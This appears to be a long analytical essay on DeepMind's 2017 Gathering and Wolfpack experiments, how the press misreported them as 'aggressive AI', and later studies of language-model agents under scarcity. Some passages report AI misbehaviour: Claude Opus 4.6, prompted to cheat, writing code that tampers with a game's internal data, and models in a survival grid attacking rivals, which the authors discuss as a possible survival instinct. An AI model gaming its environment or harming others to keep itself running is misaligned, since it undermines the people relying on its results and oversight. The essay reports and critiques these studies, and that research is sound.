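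Larger networks may also just learn faster. In the main Gathering sweep, when beam use changed late in training, it almost always rose, which gives some reason to suspect this. A small network might reach the same rate of beam use as a large one if it trained longer. Plotting beam use against training steps for both sizes, well past 40 million steps, would show whether the curves meet.

A more direct test is to record what a large network does in many situations, train a small network to copy those moves, and then let the small network play and learn as usual.

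- If it can't reproduce the tagging policy, it lacks the capacity.
- If it can, and keeps tagging as it learns, small networks had room for the policy all along but didn't find it.
- If it can, but gradually stops tagging, the policy may not pay at the level of skill a small network can maintain.

An experimenter should run these tests on many pairs, because small networks can be less consistent. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), a study of punishment and partner choice among reinforcement learners, compares networks with 64 and 128 nodes. The 95% confidence intervals for cooperation were much wider with 64 nodes. If the same is true in Gathering, a low average for small networks could come from a mix of pairs that tag as much as the large ones and pairs that hardly tag.

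### Whether network size changes the payoffs

Network size has opposite effects in Gathering and Wolfpack, even though both games can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma matrix. Leibo and colleagues take this as evidence that matrix games leave out something important.

However, they report only behavior for the different learners, not payoff matrices, so we don't know whether the matrix stayed the same as the networks grew. It could have changed even though the rules didn't, because R, P, S and T are payoffs between trained policies, and better players can earn different payoffs.

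In the worked calculation, tagging becomes worthwhile at a respawn time of 13.2 if future apples count in full. This threshold would fall to 11.6 if a larger network could complete a tag in four steps instead of eight, or to 11.0 if it instead picked apples 20% faster. Either change would make tagging worthwhile on richer maps than before. Players with larger networks might then tag more because they have more to gain, and part of the difference would appear in the matrix.

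An experimenter can check this with the existing method by forming separate pools of cooperators and defectors for each network size, then estimating a payoff matrix for each size at the same respawn time and time-out. If the matrices are the same within their error bars but the trained players still behave differently, the argument against relying on the matrix is much stronger. If greed is larger for the large networks, some of the extra tagging comes from the payoffs.

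### "No matter how we vary the scarcity"

In the blog post, Leibo and colleagues write that agents capable of more complex strategies tag more "no matter how we vary the scarcity of apples". In the accompanying graph, the large network's curve is above the small network's throughout.

This can't hold for every respawn time. The paper reports that even the learners that discounted future rewards least did not attack when apples were very abundant. A large network also gains nothing by tagging on such maps, so the two curves should meet there, apart from random or idle shots.

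The two statements are compatible if the graph doesn't extend to such rich maps, or if a small gap remains there for reasons unrelated to competition. "At every level of scarcity plotted" would be a safer summary.

### Language models sharing a limited resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that the effect of more sophisticated agents can reverse within a single game. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to use a shared resource that could serve between one and six of them, and the system overloaded if too many tried at once. Each agent ran a small language model with 124 to 410 million parameters.

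Every round, the language model forecasts demand from the numbers of recent attempts. Outside code turns the forecast into a probability that demand will fit within capacity. A separate number, the agent's disposition, sets how far the agent follows that forecast or does the opposite. Learning changes only this number, not the language model.

Johnson compared five populations of agents. The simplest had identical agents that didn't learn, and the most sophisticated had agents that used different models, learned and formed groups. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the simplest population overloaded the system least. When capacity was above about 60% of the number of agents, the two most sophisticated populations had almost no overloads. The populations differed in diversity, learning and grouping, so the result isn't evidence about the effect of network size.

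The comparison also favors the simplest population when the resource is scarce. Each of its agents independently tries to use the resource with probability C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents, so average demand matches capacity from the start. In the most sophisticated population, about three or four agents tried to use the resource each round, even when capacity was higher. The binomial formula shows that agents that tried half the time and learned nothing would produce a similar reversal.

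| Capacity, out of 7 agents | Overloads if each tries with probability C/N | Overloads if each tries half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |

At a capacity of 1, Johnson's most sophisticated population overloaded the system 91.5% of the time, close to the 94% expected from agents deciding by fair coin flips. This is partly because the starting dispositions in the two most sophisticated populations were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so if all the models made the same forecast, the average agent would try half the time. Much of the reversal may therefore come from demand that doesn't adjust to capacity.

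The game also has no equivalent of tagging, since an agent can't target or remove a rival. Trying to use the resource is no harder to carry out than holding back. Agents score a point for holding back during an overload, so some "won" most rounds when the resource had a capacity of 1, even though it was nearly always overloaded. The experiment supports the general idea that more sophisticated agents can do better or worse depending on scarcity, but it doesn't test whether a learner's capacity helps with whichever behavior is harder to learn.

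Johnson cites an experiment with larger commercial models to check that small models weren't the cause. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) put four agents in a similar game with room for two. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku in 53.8%. Agents choosing at random with a probability of one half would overload it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson warn that personality prompts or the method of adding randomness, which also varied between runs, may explain part of the difference between model sizes.

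The random baseline is a benchmark for safety, but the agents were told to maximize their own payoff. An agent wins by requesting the resource if at most one other agent does, and by holding back if all three others request it. If every agent requests with the same probability, requesting and holding back are equally good when that probability is about 65%, and the system then overloads about 57% of the time. So the smaller models were close to what self-interest alone would produce, while the larger ones requested more often than was in their own interest. A capacity of two for four agents is also at Johnson's crossover, so this experiment can't show whether larger models would do better when the resource is plentiful.

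### Gathering policies written by language models

Language models can also write a Gathering policy as code, which removes most of the difficulty of aiming. Gallego gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro functions that find the shortest path to an apple and list the rivals a beam would hit. The code could read the position of every player and apple. The model revised its code three times, each time after receiving the previous version and its test results.

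In some runs, the feedback was only the average reward per player. In others, it also included scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, although the instruction was still to maximize reward. Gallego prints one policy from each kind of run. With the extra scores, the model wrote the territorial policy that never fires the beam. With reward alone, it wrote a policy that divides the map into vertical strips and adds combat rules. A player following those rules shoots any rival it can tag immediately, chases wounded rivals within eight squares, and flees when one more hit would tag it.

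Gallego argues that the combat rules make players waste moves, but the rules seem to have done little harm overall. The table shows the average number of apples all ten players collected per step.

| Model | First attempt | Revised with reward only | Revised with reward and social scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |

The gap between the two kinds of feedback is tiny for both models, and the Claude runs with social scores ranged from 1.60 to 4.58. The results don't include beam use or the peace score, so they don't show how often players carried out the combat rules. Players that stay in separate strips may rarely meet. The printed code shows that a model can write an aggressive policy without being asked to, but not that such policies were common or did much harm.

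The ten players shared one program and one goal, so these policies also don't test whether more capable players tag more when they compete. A closer test would have the model write code for one player against nine fixed opponents, and would report only that player's harvest. If stronger models then wrote more effective tagging code on scarce maps, the result would resemble the effect of network size in the 2017 experiment.

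Gallego separately tested attacks on the game's software by prompting Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to cheat. The model wrote five policies that altered the game's internal data. Gallego measured these in Cleanup, not Gathering, and found no such cheating in the ordinary runs. One attack set every rival's time-out to infinity, which resembles permanent tagging. Against simple players that never cleaned the river, it raised the attacker's reward from 17 to 103. Against players that did clean, the attacker earned 103, compared with 104 without cheating, because it had removed the players who kept the apples growing.

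## How the press reported aggressive AI

News reports in February 2017 presented the Gathering sweep as a story about an AI that attacks when it feels it is losing, but the players had no way of knowing whether they were losing. Several reporters also wrote that the players turned on each other partway through a game as the apples ran out, which did not happen. Most outlets also reported the cooperation in Wolfpack, so in that respect the coverage was fairer than its headlines.

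### How the story spread

DeepMind's website dates its blog post to 2 February 2017, but the post probably appeared a week later. *Google just found the one question it can’t yet answer* (Kahn, 2017) reported for Bloomberg that DeepMind had put the paper online on Thursday, which was 9 February. *News distortion example* (2017), a blog post written on Monday 13 February, also placed DeepMind's post in the previous week.

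Wired UK covered the research that Thursday, in an article that survives as a copy on a blog. Burgess (2017), in *Google Deep Mind AI adapts to the environment it is in*, wrote that AI could act aggressively when it "feels it is going to lose out". The headline on the blog's copy repeats this idea. A bookmark from 16 February shows that the original page had a milder title, WIRED UK's *DeepMind's AI can learn to act aggressively* (2017).

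Other outlets soon picked up the idea. On 13 February, Martin (2017) wrote in the Daily Express article *Google’s DeepMind becomes ‘highly aggressive’ when stressed warns search giant* that the AI chose such strategies "when it is in fear of losing". The popular science site ScienceAlert said it attacks when it "feels like it's about to lose", and IBTimes UK's *Google's DeepMind tests AI vs AI to see if they become 'aggressive'* has similar wording. ScienceAlert's story was out by 14 February, when the Greek news site Proto Thema (2017) ran a copy.

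The Express headline wrongly attributed a warning to DeepMind. In the blog post, Leibo and colleagues presented the research as a way to understand systems such as economies and traffic. Martin also treated "DeepMind" as the name of a single AI that had beaten a Go champion and was now continuing its "ruthless streak". DeepMind is the company, and the players in Gathering were small new networks that began by moving at random.

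Kahn's report ran under several headlines, including IoT World Today's *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate* (2017), which came with a picture of a killer robot, and TechCentral's *Will robots kill us?* (2017). Kahn was partly responsible for this framing, since he opens by asking whether our "robot overlords" will kill us or cooperate. The rest of his report is among the most accurate press accounts.

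Outlets kept publishing the story well after that month. Nature World News (2017) ran a version on 13 March, and IFLScience later published an undated article looking back at the 2017 paper. Twenty months after the first reports, The Washington Times (2018) printed a column by Cheryl Chumley in which the AI systems would "shoot to injure, stop or even kill", although a tagged player in Gathering returns after a time-out. Chumley's first sentence dates the discovery to "a few months ago", but she later dates it to more than a year ago. ScienceAlert has also reissued its story, which still opens with the Terminator films.

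### A quotation joined from two sources

Martin, ScienceAlert, Chumley and HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* all quote Leibo as telling Wired about "the greed motivation", but he didn't say this to Wired. In Burgess's article, Leibo says that some aspects of human-like behavior emerge from the environment and learning. Burgess credits the next two sentences, about abundance and greed, to the paper, where one appears in a figure caption and the other in the results section. The later outlets combined all three sentences into a single spoken quotation, while IBTimes UK correctly credited the greed sentence to the researchers' writing.

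The sentence explains why T exceeds R in the paper's payoff matrices, but mistakenly presenting it as a remark to a reporter makes it sound like a scientist is describing what an AI wants.

### Players can't tell who is winning

Gathering has no winner or loser. A player gets a reward of 1 for each apple and nothing for having more than its rival. It sees only the nearby part of the map, and Leibo and colleagues mention no score in that view. The player also has no memory, so it can't keep count. Two identical networks with the same view would therefore rate every action the same, even if one player were 50 apples ahead and the other 50 behind.

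Burgess may have got the idea of losing from a misread term. The paper links aggressive policies to scarce resources and the possibility of "costly action", which he and IBTimes UK both explain as "not getting a reward". In the paper, the cost is the length of the time-out after a tag. If it were the risk of going without apples, "feels it is going to lose out" would be a less surprising paraphrase.

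"Fear" does appear in the paper, but as the name for P − S, which concerns being exploited, not coming second.

### Separate training runs, not one worsening game

Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* (2017) describes two agents that start out peaceful and become more aggressive as "the fruit pile dwindled". HuffPost UK and ScienceAlert describe a similar sequence. But the experimenters never reduced the supply during a game, and each pair trained with a single fruit respawn time.

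Suppose a sweep covers apple respawn times of 10, 20 and 40 steps, with a separate pair of players trained at each. The pair trained at 40 never plays on a map where apples return in 10. If it fires more than the others, we learn that training with scarce apples produced players that fire more, but not what the pair trained at 10 would do if its apples became scarce. That pair might start firing, or it might keep looking for apples because it had little chance to learn that tagging helps. To find out, we would have to test trained players at a new level of scarcity.

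The two accounts also suggest different precautions. If peaceful players turned hostile whenever supplies fell, someone running such a system would need to watch the supplies. The sweep's results are instead a reason to find out what conditions the players trained in.

DeepMind's blog post is easy to misread as describing a series of events in one game. Leibo and colleagues write there that "as the number of apples is reduced, the agents learn" that tagging may be better. Kahn avoided this ambiguity by explaining that researchers could vary how often apples appeared.

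Apples can still run low for a while within an episode if players collect them all on a map where they regrow slowly. Players may even fire more at those moments, but the sweep can't show this because the beam-use rate is an average that includes the rest of the episode. The press account fits the commons game of Perolat and colleagues somewhat better, although the change in that game took hundreds of episodes.

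### Larger networks in both games

ScienceAlert wrote that sabotage and greed appeared only with "more and more complex forms of DeepMind". Leibo and colleagues compared just two network sizes, and the smaller networks also fired more as apples became scarcer. The larger networks fired even more in Gathering but hunted alone less in Wolfpack. ScienceAlert and HuffPost UK both described Wolfpack but didn't mention that larger networks had the opposite effect there, so their readers could easily conclude that smarter AI is generally more aggressive.

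Kahn explained that larger networks helped with whichever behavior was more complex, and Engadget explained why aiming at a moving player might be difficult. SiliconANGLE's *DeepMind's AIs can fight or cooperate* (2017) and Morris's Fortune article *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate* (2017) give both results.

| Report | Date | Players "feel" they may lose | Covers Wolfpack | Reports the reversal |
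|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgess, Wired UK | 9 Feb 2017 | yes | yes | no |
| Kahn, Bloomberg | 9 Feb 2017 | no | yes | yes |
| Engadget | 9 Feb 2017 | no | yes | yes |
| SiliconANGLE | 9 Feb 2017 | no | yes | yes |
| Morris, Fortune | 12 Feb 2017 | no | yes | yes |
| Martin, Daily Express | 13 Feb 2017 | yes | no | no |
| ScienceAlert | Feb 2017, later reissued | yes | yes | no |
| HuffPost UK | undated | no | yes | no |
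| IBTimes UK | undated | yes | yes | no |
| IFLScience | undated | as a claim by others | yes | yes |
| The Washington Times | 9 Oct 2018 | no | no | no |

Nine of these eleven reports cover Wolfpack, and five include the reversal. IBTimes UK gives only the Wolfpack half. IFLScience wrongly reports that the more complex networks learned to cooperate "faster", whereas the 2017 result concerns how often they cooperated. *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), a blog post from REINS, a research project at Utrecht University, also makes an error: it swaps the network-size results for the two games.

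### What tagging earned

ScienceAlert pointed out that a successful tag earns no reward in itself, but explained that removing the rival lets the attacker collect more apples. Without that explanation, the attacks could look gratuitous. HuffPost UK likewise wrote that the game rewarded aggression. Leibo and colleagues write that competition over the apples is the only potential motive for tagging.

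Morris concluded more broadly that smart robots have "no inherent hesitation" to harm each other and presumably wouldn't hesitate to harm people either. The parameter sweep can't support the claim about people, because the game had no humans in it and gave players no reason to hold back except the apples they would miss by attacking.

Mike Loukides of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media understated what the experiment showed. In *Artificial intelligence*, Loukides (2017) argued that it tells us "nothing at all", because an AI playing a game that allows lasers will naturally fire them. But the experiment found that players trained with plentiful apples used the beam less, even though every player in the sweep had it. His point that a computer wouldn't shoot out of fear or for fun was better supported.

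Payne (2017), in *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines*, argued that humans evolved to cooperate within groups under pressure from war between groups, while DeepMind's players cooperated or fought only for individual gain. Even if the players behave like humans in the game, then, it doesn't follow that they do so for the same reasons.

### What Leibo told reporters

Leibo told Kahn by email that whether agents learn to cooperate or compete depends strongly on their environment. He also said the agents had no short-term memory and so couldn't infer each other's intent. He thought it would be interesting to give future agents the ability to reason about others' beliefs and goals.

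In the gameplay videos, a player that fires back after being hit is responding only to what is in view at that moment, though it looks as if it is retaliating. None of the other reports in the table includes the remark about memory.

Leibo described the work to Burgess as research on the fundamentals of cooperation that might have uses later. He gave the example of testing a new traffic light in a model before installing it at an intersection.

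### "Aggressiveness", "greed" and "cognitive capacity"

In the paper, Leibo and colleagues use "highly aggressive" to describe policies learned with scarce apples or long time-outs, but reporters applied the phrase to the AI as a whole. The main text of the blog post used milder words than "aggressive" and "greed", but both still appeared in the news. Avoiding those words didn't guarantee calm coverage either, since Kahn used neither and still began with robot overlords.

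There is a good case for using such words as technical terms, because each refers to something another researcher can calculate or count. Aggressiveness is the beam-use rate, greed is T − R, and cognitive capacity is the number of hidden units. Leibo and colleagues took their dilemma conditions from earlier work, and keeping the names "greed" and "fear" lets readers compare the new games with older ones. They also state that their learners have no internal variables that directly correspond to the factors psychologists study.

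That case is strongest for "greed" and "fear", which have no equally short neutral names. It is weaker for "aggressiveness", because "beam-use rate" was already available and doesn't imply that every shot was an attack. It is weakest for "cognitive capacity", because "network size" is just as short and describes exactly what the experimenters changed. The looser term also made it easy for Kahn and ScienceAlert to write about "more intelligent" agents.

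## What a sweep can show about an agent's dispositions

A disposition is an agent's stable tendency to respond in a certain way across situations. The 2017 sweeps don't measure dispositions, because Leibo and colleagues trained new players at every setting and reported each pair's firing rate only for the setting where it had trained. To find a disposition, an experimenter has to keep one trained player and change its circumstances.

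Three questions need separate experiments:

- What does a learning process produce in a given environment?
- How does one trained agent respond when scarcity changes?
- Does its tendency hold across tasks?

The sweeps answer only the question about learning.

### Why the result about learning still matters

The players earned reward only for apples, but when apples were scarce and they had a way to remove a rival, they learned to use it. An engineer therefore could not predict the attacks just by looking for something in the reward function that encourages them.

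Learning agents do not always find the policies that would earn them the most reward, so the sweep shows more than reward-seekers doing what is rewarded. Tagging takes two hits on a moving target and its benefit arrives later, yet small networks without memory learned it from a random start.

Anyone about to train a system also needs to know this result. A company that trains new agents for each site cares less about the character of any one trained agent than about what training at the next site will produce. Leibo and colleagues suggest using the same method to simulate outside interventions, and a designer could use it to compare a richer map with a shorter time-out before building anything.

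The players could behave this way without preferring to exclude each other. They may just collect apples by whatever means they learned in training, and the sweep's results fit both descriptions equally well.

### Moving trained players to other levels of scarcity

An experiment could answer the question about changing scarcity with little compute. It would train pairs of agents at each respawn time, then run every pair at every respawn time with learning and random exploration switched off. With ten pairs at each of five respawn times and 100 episodes per test, the tests would take 25 million steps, compared with 2 billion for training the 50 pairs.

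The invented beam-use rates below show why the extra tests are worth running. Each cell gives the rates for one group of players at respawn times of 10, 20 and 40, in that order.

| Trained at respawn time | Fixed habit | Response to current supply | Response learned only under scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.10 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.10 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 |
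| 40 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.10 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.10 |

In all three columns, players tested under the conditions they trained in score 0.01, 0.04 and 0.10. A sweep like the 2017 one records only those three numbers, so its results would be the same for every column.

If the players had fixed habits, an aggressive pair would stay aggressive after moving to a resource-rich map, but if they all responded to the current supply, their training history would hardly matter.

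The last column shows that players trained at 40 fire at a rate of 0.01 on the rich map, the same rate as players that never learned to tag. Both groups would pass a pre-release test with plentiful apples, and only a test with scarce apples would tell them apart.

Real results could also show high rates of beam use wherever agents play outside their training setting. This would more likely reflect inaccurate value estimates than hostility. A network that has rarely seen a map without apples has had little training to correct its estimates there, so it may give the beam the highest value by accident. Counting completed tags would help distinguish the two explanations, because stray shots seldom hit a rival twice.

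Leibo and colleagues came close to running this experiment. To estimate payoff matrices, they played trained policies at settings other than the ones the policies were trained in, but they reported only the rewards and not how often the players fired.

### What a player without memory can respond to

A Gathering player has no memory and never sees the respawn time, so it can respond to scarcity only through what is in view, mainly the number of ripe apples.

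An experimenter can test directly how the agent responds to scarcity by editing saved frames of what it saw. The experimenter can take a few thousand frames in which a rival is within range, delete the apples from each, and count how often the agent's preferred action changes to firing the beam. Adding apples to frames without any gives the reverse test. Some edited frames will be unlike anything the agent saw in training, so the experimenter should prefer edits that produce plausible maps.

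McKee and colleagues offer another useful measure, expected action variation, which estimates the chance that two agents drawn from a group choose different actions in the same situation. In Gathering, it would compare players trained at 10 with players trained at 40 on a common set of views. If they nearly always chose the same actions, the gap in their beam use would come from the views they usually encounter rather than from different policies.

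A sweep needs to control each player's partner as carefully as the supply of apples. If a pair moves together to a map with fewer apples and both players fire more, each may be reacting to the other's new movements rather than to the scarcity. Testing every player against one standard partner that never fires removes that explanation. Repeating the test with a standard partner that fires often would show how much a player's firing depends on its partner.

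### Training one player across every level

The experimenter can also draw a new respawn time for each episode and train a single player on all of them. If that player fires rarely when the respawn time is 10 and often when it is 40, it has learned to respond to supply. If it fires at a rate of 0.05 at every respawn time, it has either learned a compromise or failed to tell the levels apart, and the edited frames can help determine which.

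A sweep should include some parameter levels that were left out of training. A player trained at 10, 20 and 40 could be tested at 30, which is within the training range, and at 80, which is outside it. A smooth response at 30 is weak evidence of a general rule, since what the player sees there resembles what it saw in training, but a sensible response at 80 would be stronger evidence.

Changing the apple supply halfway through an episode would test the claim several newspapers made in 2017 that players turned on each other as the apples ran out.

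McKee and colleagues ran a much larger version of this kind of test. They trained players on sets of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated maps and tested them on 100 new maps. In all four of their games, the gap between results on familiar and unfamiliar maps shrank as the training set grew, and was close to zero by about 1,000 maps. HarvestPatch, their apple game with a tagging beam, has patches of varying density, so its players trained across many levels of scarcity.

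However, they measured rewards, not tagging, and their results with mixed groups show why we can't infer one from the other. A player did best in HarvestPatch when it had trained on one map and the other five players had trained on 10,000, and worst when it had trained on 10,000 and the others on one. A player's reward depends heavily on how the other players behave, so a high reward is little evidence of whether the player itself was greedy or restrained.

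### Changing the map, the partner and the weapon

A tendency to exclude rivals should survive changes that leave its purpose intact. Each change rules out a narrower explanation.

Moving the player to a new map with the same beam tests whether it had merely learned a few good firing positions. If it keeps tagging, the skill doesn't depend on the layout. If it stops tagging and also fails to find apples, it has failed to cope with the new map and may still have the tendency to tag.

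Setting the time-out to zero makes tagging useless, because a tagged rival is never removed from the game. A frozen network can't learn this and will mostly keep firing, so the test is informative only if the agent keeps learning and we measure how long it continues to fire. If it stopped quickly, that would mean its tagging depends on the apples that tagging brings. Psychologists use similar tests to separate habits from goal-directed behavior in animals.

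The hardest change is to replace the beam with something else, such as a gate that shuts the rival out. The original network has no action for closing a gate, so it needs more training. The test is then whether a player that used to tag learns to use the gate faster than a new player does.

A previously trained agent might start faster only because it can already find apples and track a moving rival. A fair comparison would be with agents trained to follow a rival without harming it. If the agents that had learned to tag still learned to shut the gate sooner, they would have carried over something closer to a tendency to exclude rivals.

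*OpenSocialJax* shows how much a change of partner can matter for language models. Claude Opus 5.5 played two games, first in teams of five copies and then as one member of a team of five different models. In one game the players clean a shared river, and in the other they harvest an orchard whose apples regrow only near other apples.

In the orchard, teams of Claude copies kept apples growing much longer than teams of any other model. When Claude played with other models, it stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard emptied as fast as it did for the other models' own teams. In the river game, Claude kept cleaning when it played with other models. Its share of the work grew while two of them almost stopped cleaning, and it earned far less than in a team of its own copies.

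Whether Claude's cooperation held across the two games depends on how we describe it. Claude's behavior in the orchard doesn't fit the description that it restrains itself for the group. Its behavior in both games does fit the description that it contributes where one agent's effort can keep the resource going, because one cleaner could sustain the river but one restrained picker couldn't save the orchard. Since each game was run with three random seeds, this second description is a reasonable guess to test on a new game, not an established trait.

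### Language models in a world without food

Experiments on language models come closer to showing a single agent's dispositions, because an experimenter can put the same fixed model into many situations. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) did this with eight models on a 30 × 30 grid. An agent loses energy at every step, gains it from food, and "dies" when it runs out. It can share energy with a neighbor or kill the neighbor and take its energy.

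In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each, and there was no food. An agent used one unit per step when standing still and two when moving. In half the runs, the prompt included one extra sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, standard prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
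|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |

(In their text, Masumori and Ikegami describe Gemini 2.5 Flash as peaceful only under the standard prompt, which is the reverse of their own table.)

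They don't state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each is based on six trials. The averages for sharing are also consistent with six. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 2.83 transfers per trial with a standard deviation of 6.94, which is exactly what one trial with 17 transfers and five with none would give.

With six trials per cell, GPT-4o attacked five times under the standard prompt and once under the "game" prompt. An exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.08, so a gap at least this large would occur about one time in twelve if the added sentence made no difference. A model that attacked in none of its six trials could also have a true attack rate as high as 46%, the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval.

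The evidence for a difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is somewhat stronger. Comparing five attacks with none gives a p-value of 0.015, but the comparison uses the most extreme model, which was chosen after the results were known.

The two-agent trials also had no comparison condition with plentiful food. Masumori and Ikegami ran larger simulations that included food, and a few models attacked in those too, but the simulations also differed from the trials in the number of agents, their starting energy and the length of the run. Showing that scarcity raised the attack rate would require repeating the two-agent trial with food added and nothing else changed.

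### Instinct or role

Masumori and Ikegami take the attacks as evidence of "genuine survival instincts". They argue that human writing is full of reasoning about staying alive, and that models trained on it reproduce this reasoning when they are under threat. In their view, the fall in GPT-4o's attacks under the "game" prompt supports this, because the model rarely attacked unless survival seemed real.

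The same fall also fits a simpler explanation, that the model is playing the role the prompt sets up. The standard prompt tells the agent that it can die and can "attack and kill" others, and asks for its thoughts and feelings, which reads like the opening of a survival story. One agent announced, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings." On this explanation, adding a sentence about a game changes the story, so the model plays the character differently.

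Framing could matter under both accounts, so the "game" prompt can't be used to distinguish them. If anything, it is evidence against calling the tendency stable, since the rules, the energy and the consequences on the grid were the same in both versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged 50% looks steadier, but with only six trials per prompt, a large change could easily be missed.

Masumori and Ikegami checked some of the wording. In preliminary runs, they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" and saw similar behavior, though they give no figures. A fuller check would keep the same rules but remove all language about death. For example, agents could lose points and leave the grid at zero. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length as the one about games would show whether any small edit shifts the results as much as that sentence did.

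The two accounts matter because they predict harmful behavior in different situations. If the model has something like a survival instinct, we should expect it to protect itself whenever its continued operation is at risk, even when the prompt doesn't read like a story. If it is playing a role, it should attack when the text resembles a survival story, even if nothing is at stake for it. Role-play could still do harm, because a model connected to real tools could use them to act out the part.

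Masumori and Ikegami ran a second task that lets us compare the same models across situations. They told agents to fetch a treasure within 20 steps. The route was safe in one version, but in the other the agents had to cross poison that, according to the prompt, would soon kill them.

| Model | Attacked in the trial without food | Followed the instruction to cross poison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 33.3% |
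| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 33.3% |

Across the eight models, the correlation between attacking and avoiding the poison is about −0.01. If one survival instinct drove both results, the models that attacked most should also have avoided the poison most. GPT-4o fits this pattern, but the two Gemini models attacked in half their trials and usually walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly refused the poison but never attacked, and it gave energy away.

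Some models may also have a strong reluctance to harm others, which would hide the instinct in the attack trial. If so, both tendencies affect the models' behavior, and neither test measures one of them alone.

Agents may also avoid the poison for the sake of the task rather than self-preservation, since a dead agent can't bring back treasure. Models that always followed the instruction advanced only about 6.7 steps north, compared with 13 to 14 on the safe map, so the poison may have stopped them on the way. If so, models that turned back may have judged the task impossible. GPT-4o mini followed the instruction only half the time even when the way was safe, so poor navigation probably explains part of its score.

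### Fewer jobs in the Energy Society

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) varied scarcity more directly. Five agents, each running a different small language model, earn energy by answering exam questions and use some for every word they generate. Larger models use more per word. An agent with no energy stops until another agent donates some.

The researchers expected the agents to struggle when they cut the number of available jobs from 12 to 6 per round, but the results were mixed. When the agents competed, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds, as they had with 12 jobs. The average time Qwen3-8B lasted fell from 14.0 rounds to 9.2, while the average for Qwen3.5-9B rose from 5.2 to 7.2. Both changes are small compared with the variation between the five runs at each setting.

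When the agents shared a goal, two of the small models did better with fewer jobs, earning almost 1.3 units of energy for each unit spent, up from about 0.9. They chose more of the hard, high-reward questions, answered more of them correctly, and spent less energy on deciding. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a shorter list may have made the choice easier.

Six jobs may still be too many to cause conflict, however, since each of the five agents could have one. In the worked calculation for Gathering, removing a rival starts to benefit a player only when the map can't supply both players at full speed. Here only the best jobs were scarce, since the number of hard ones fell from four to two. Offering three jobs to five agents would come closer to the Gathering sweep.

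In another experiment, agents could sabotage a job so that it paid nobody. Qwen3-8B did this four times when competing, and no other model did it at all. This is weak evidence about aggression under scarcity, because the researchers kept all 12 jobs available. Sabotage also didn't benefit an agent told to maximize its own energy, because it used up the agent's turn and destroyed a reward. Tagging a rival in Gathering, by contrast, leaves the apples for the attacker. A better equivalent to tagging would shut one rival out of the job market for several rounds, and experimenters would offer this option both when jobs are few and when they are many.

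The agents' advice to each other is a more promising place to look for exclusion. Before each round, every agent recommended an action to all the others. Competing agents more often recommended the same job to several rivals while choosing something else themselves. Since successful agents split the pay for a shared job, this advice can leave rivals with less energy and keep other jobs free. The pattern could also come from careless planning. Checking whether it grows as jobs become scarcer would help distinguish exclusion from carelessness.

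Hansen and colleagues told their agents to survive, so the agents were following instructions when they tried to stay active, and no instinct is needed to explain their behavior. The researchers use "survival" only as an analogy, warn that different wording could change the results considerably, and note that the metaphor risks making AI systems seem more human than they are.

### Measuring a tendency instead of counting an action

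Researchers now often use "propensity" for what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object to measuring propensity with a single overall rate. Such a rate depends on the mix of situations in the test, and it can lead researchers to confuse a tendency with an ability.

Both objections apply to the beam-use rate, which also depends on a player's aim. A player that fires only when no apples are in view will fire often on a map with few apples and rarely on a map with many, even though its policy is the same.

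Their alternative scores each test item by how strong a tendency an agent can have and still answer well. Suppose an agent prefers red things and must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. The agent's answers to many such items show how strong its preference is.

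For an item that an agent answers well only if its tendency θ lies between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, the chance of success is proportional to

σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and a sets how steep it is. The estimate of θ is the value that makes the agent's actual answers most likely. Too little of the tendency causes failure at one end, and too much causes it at the other.

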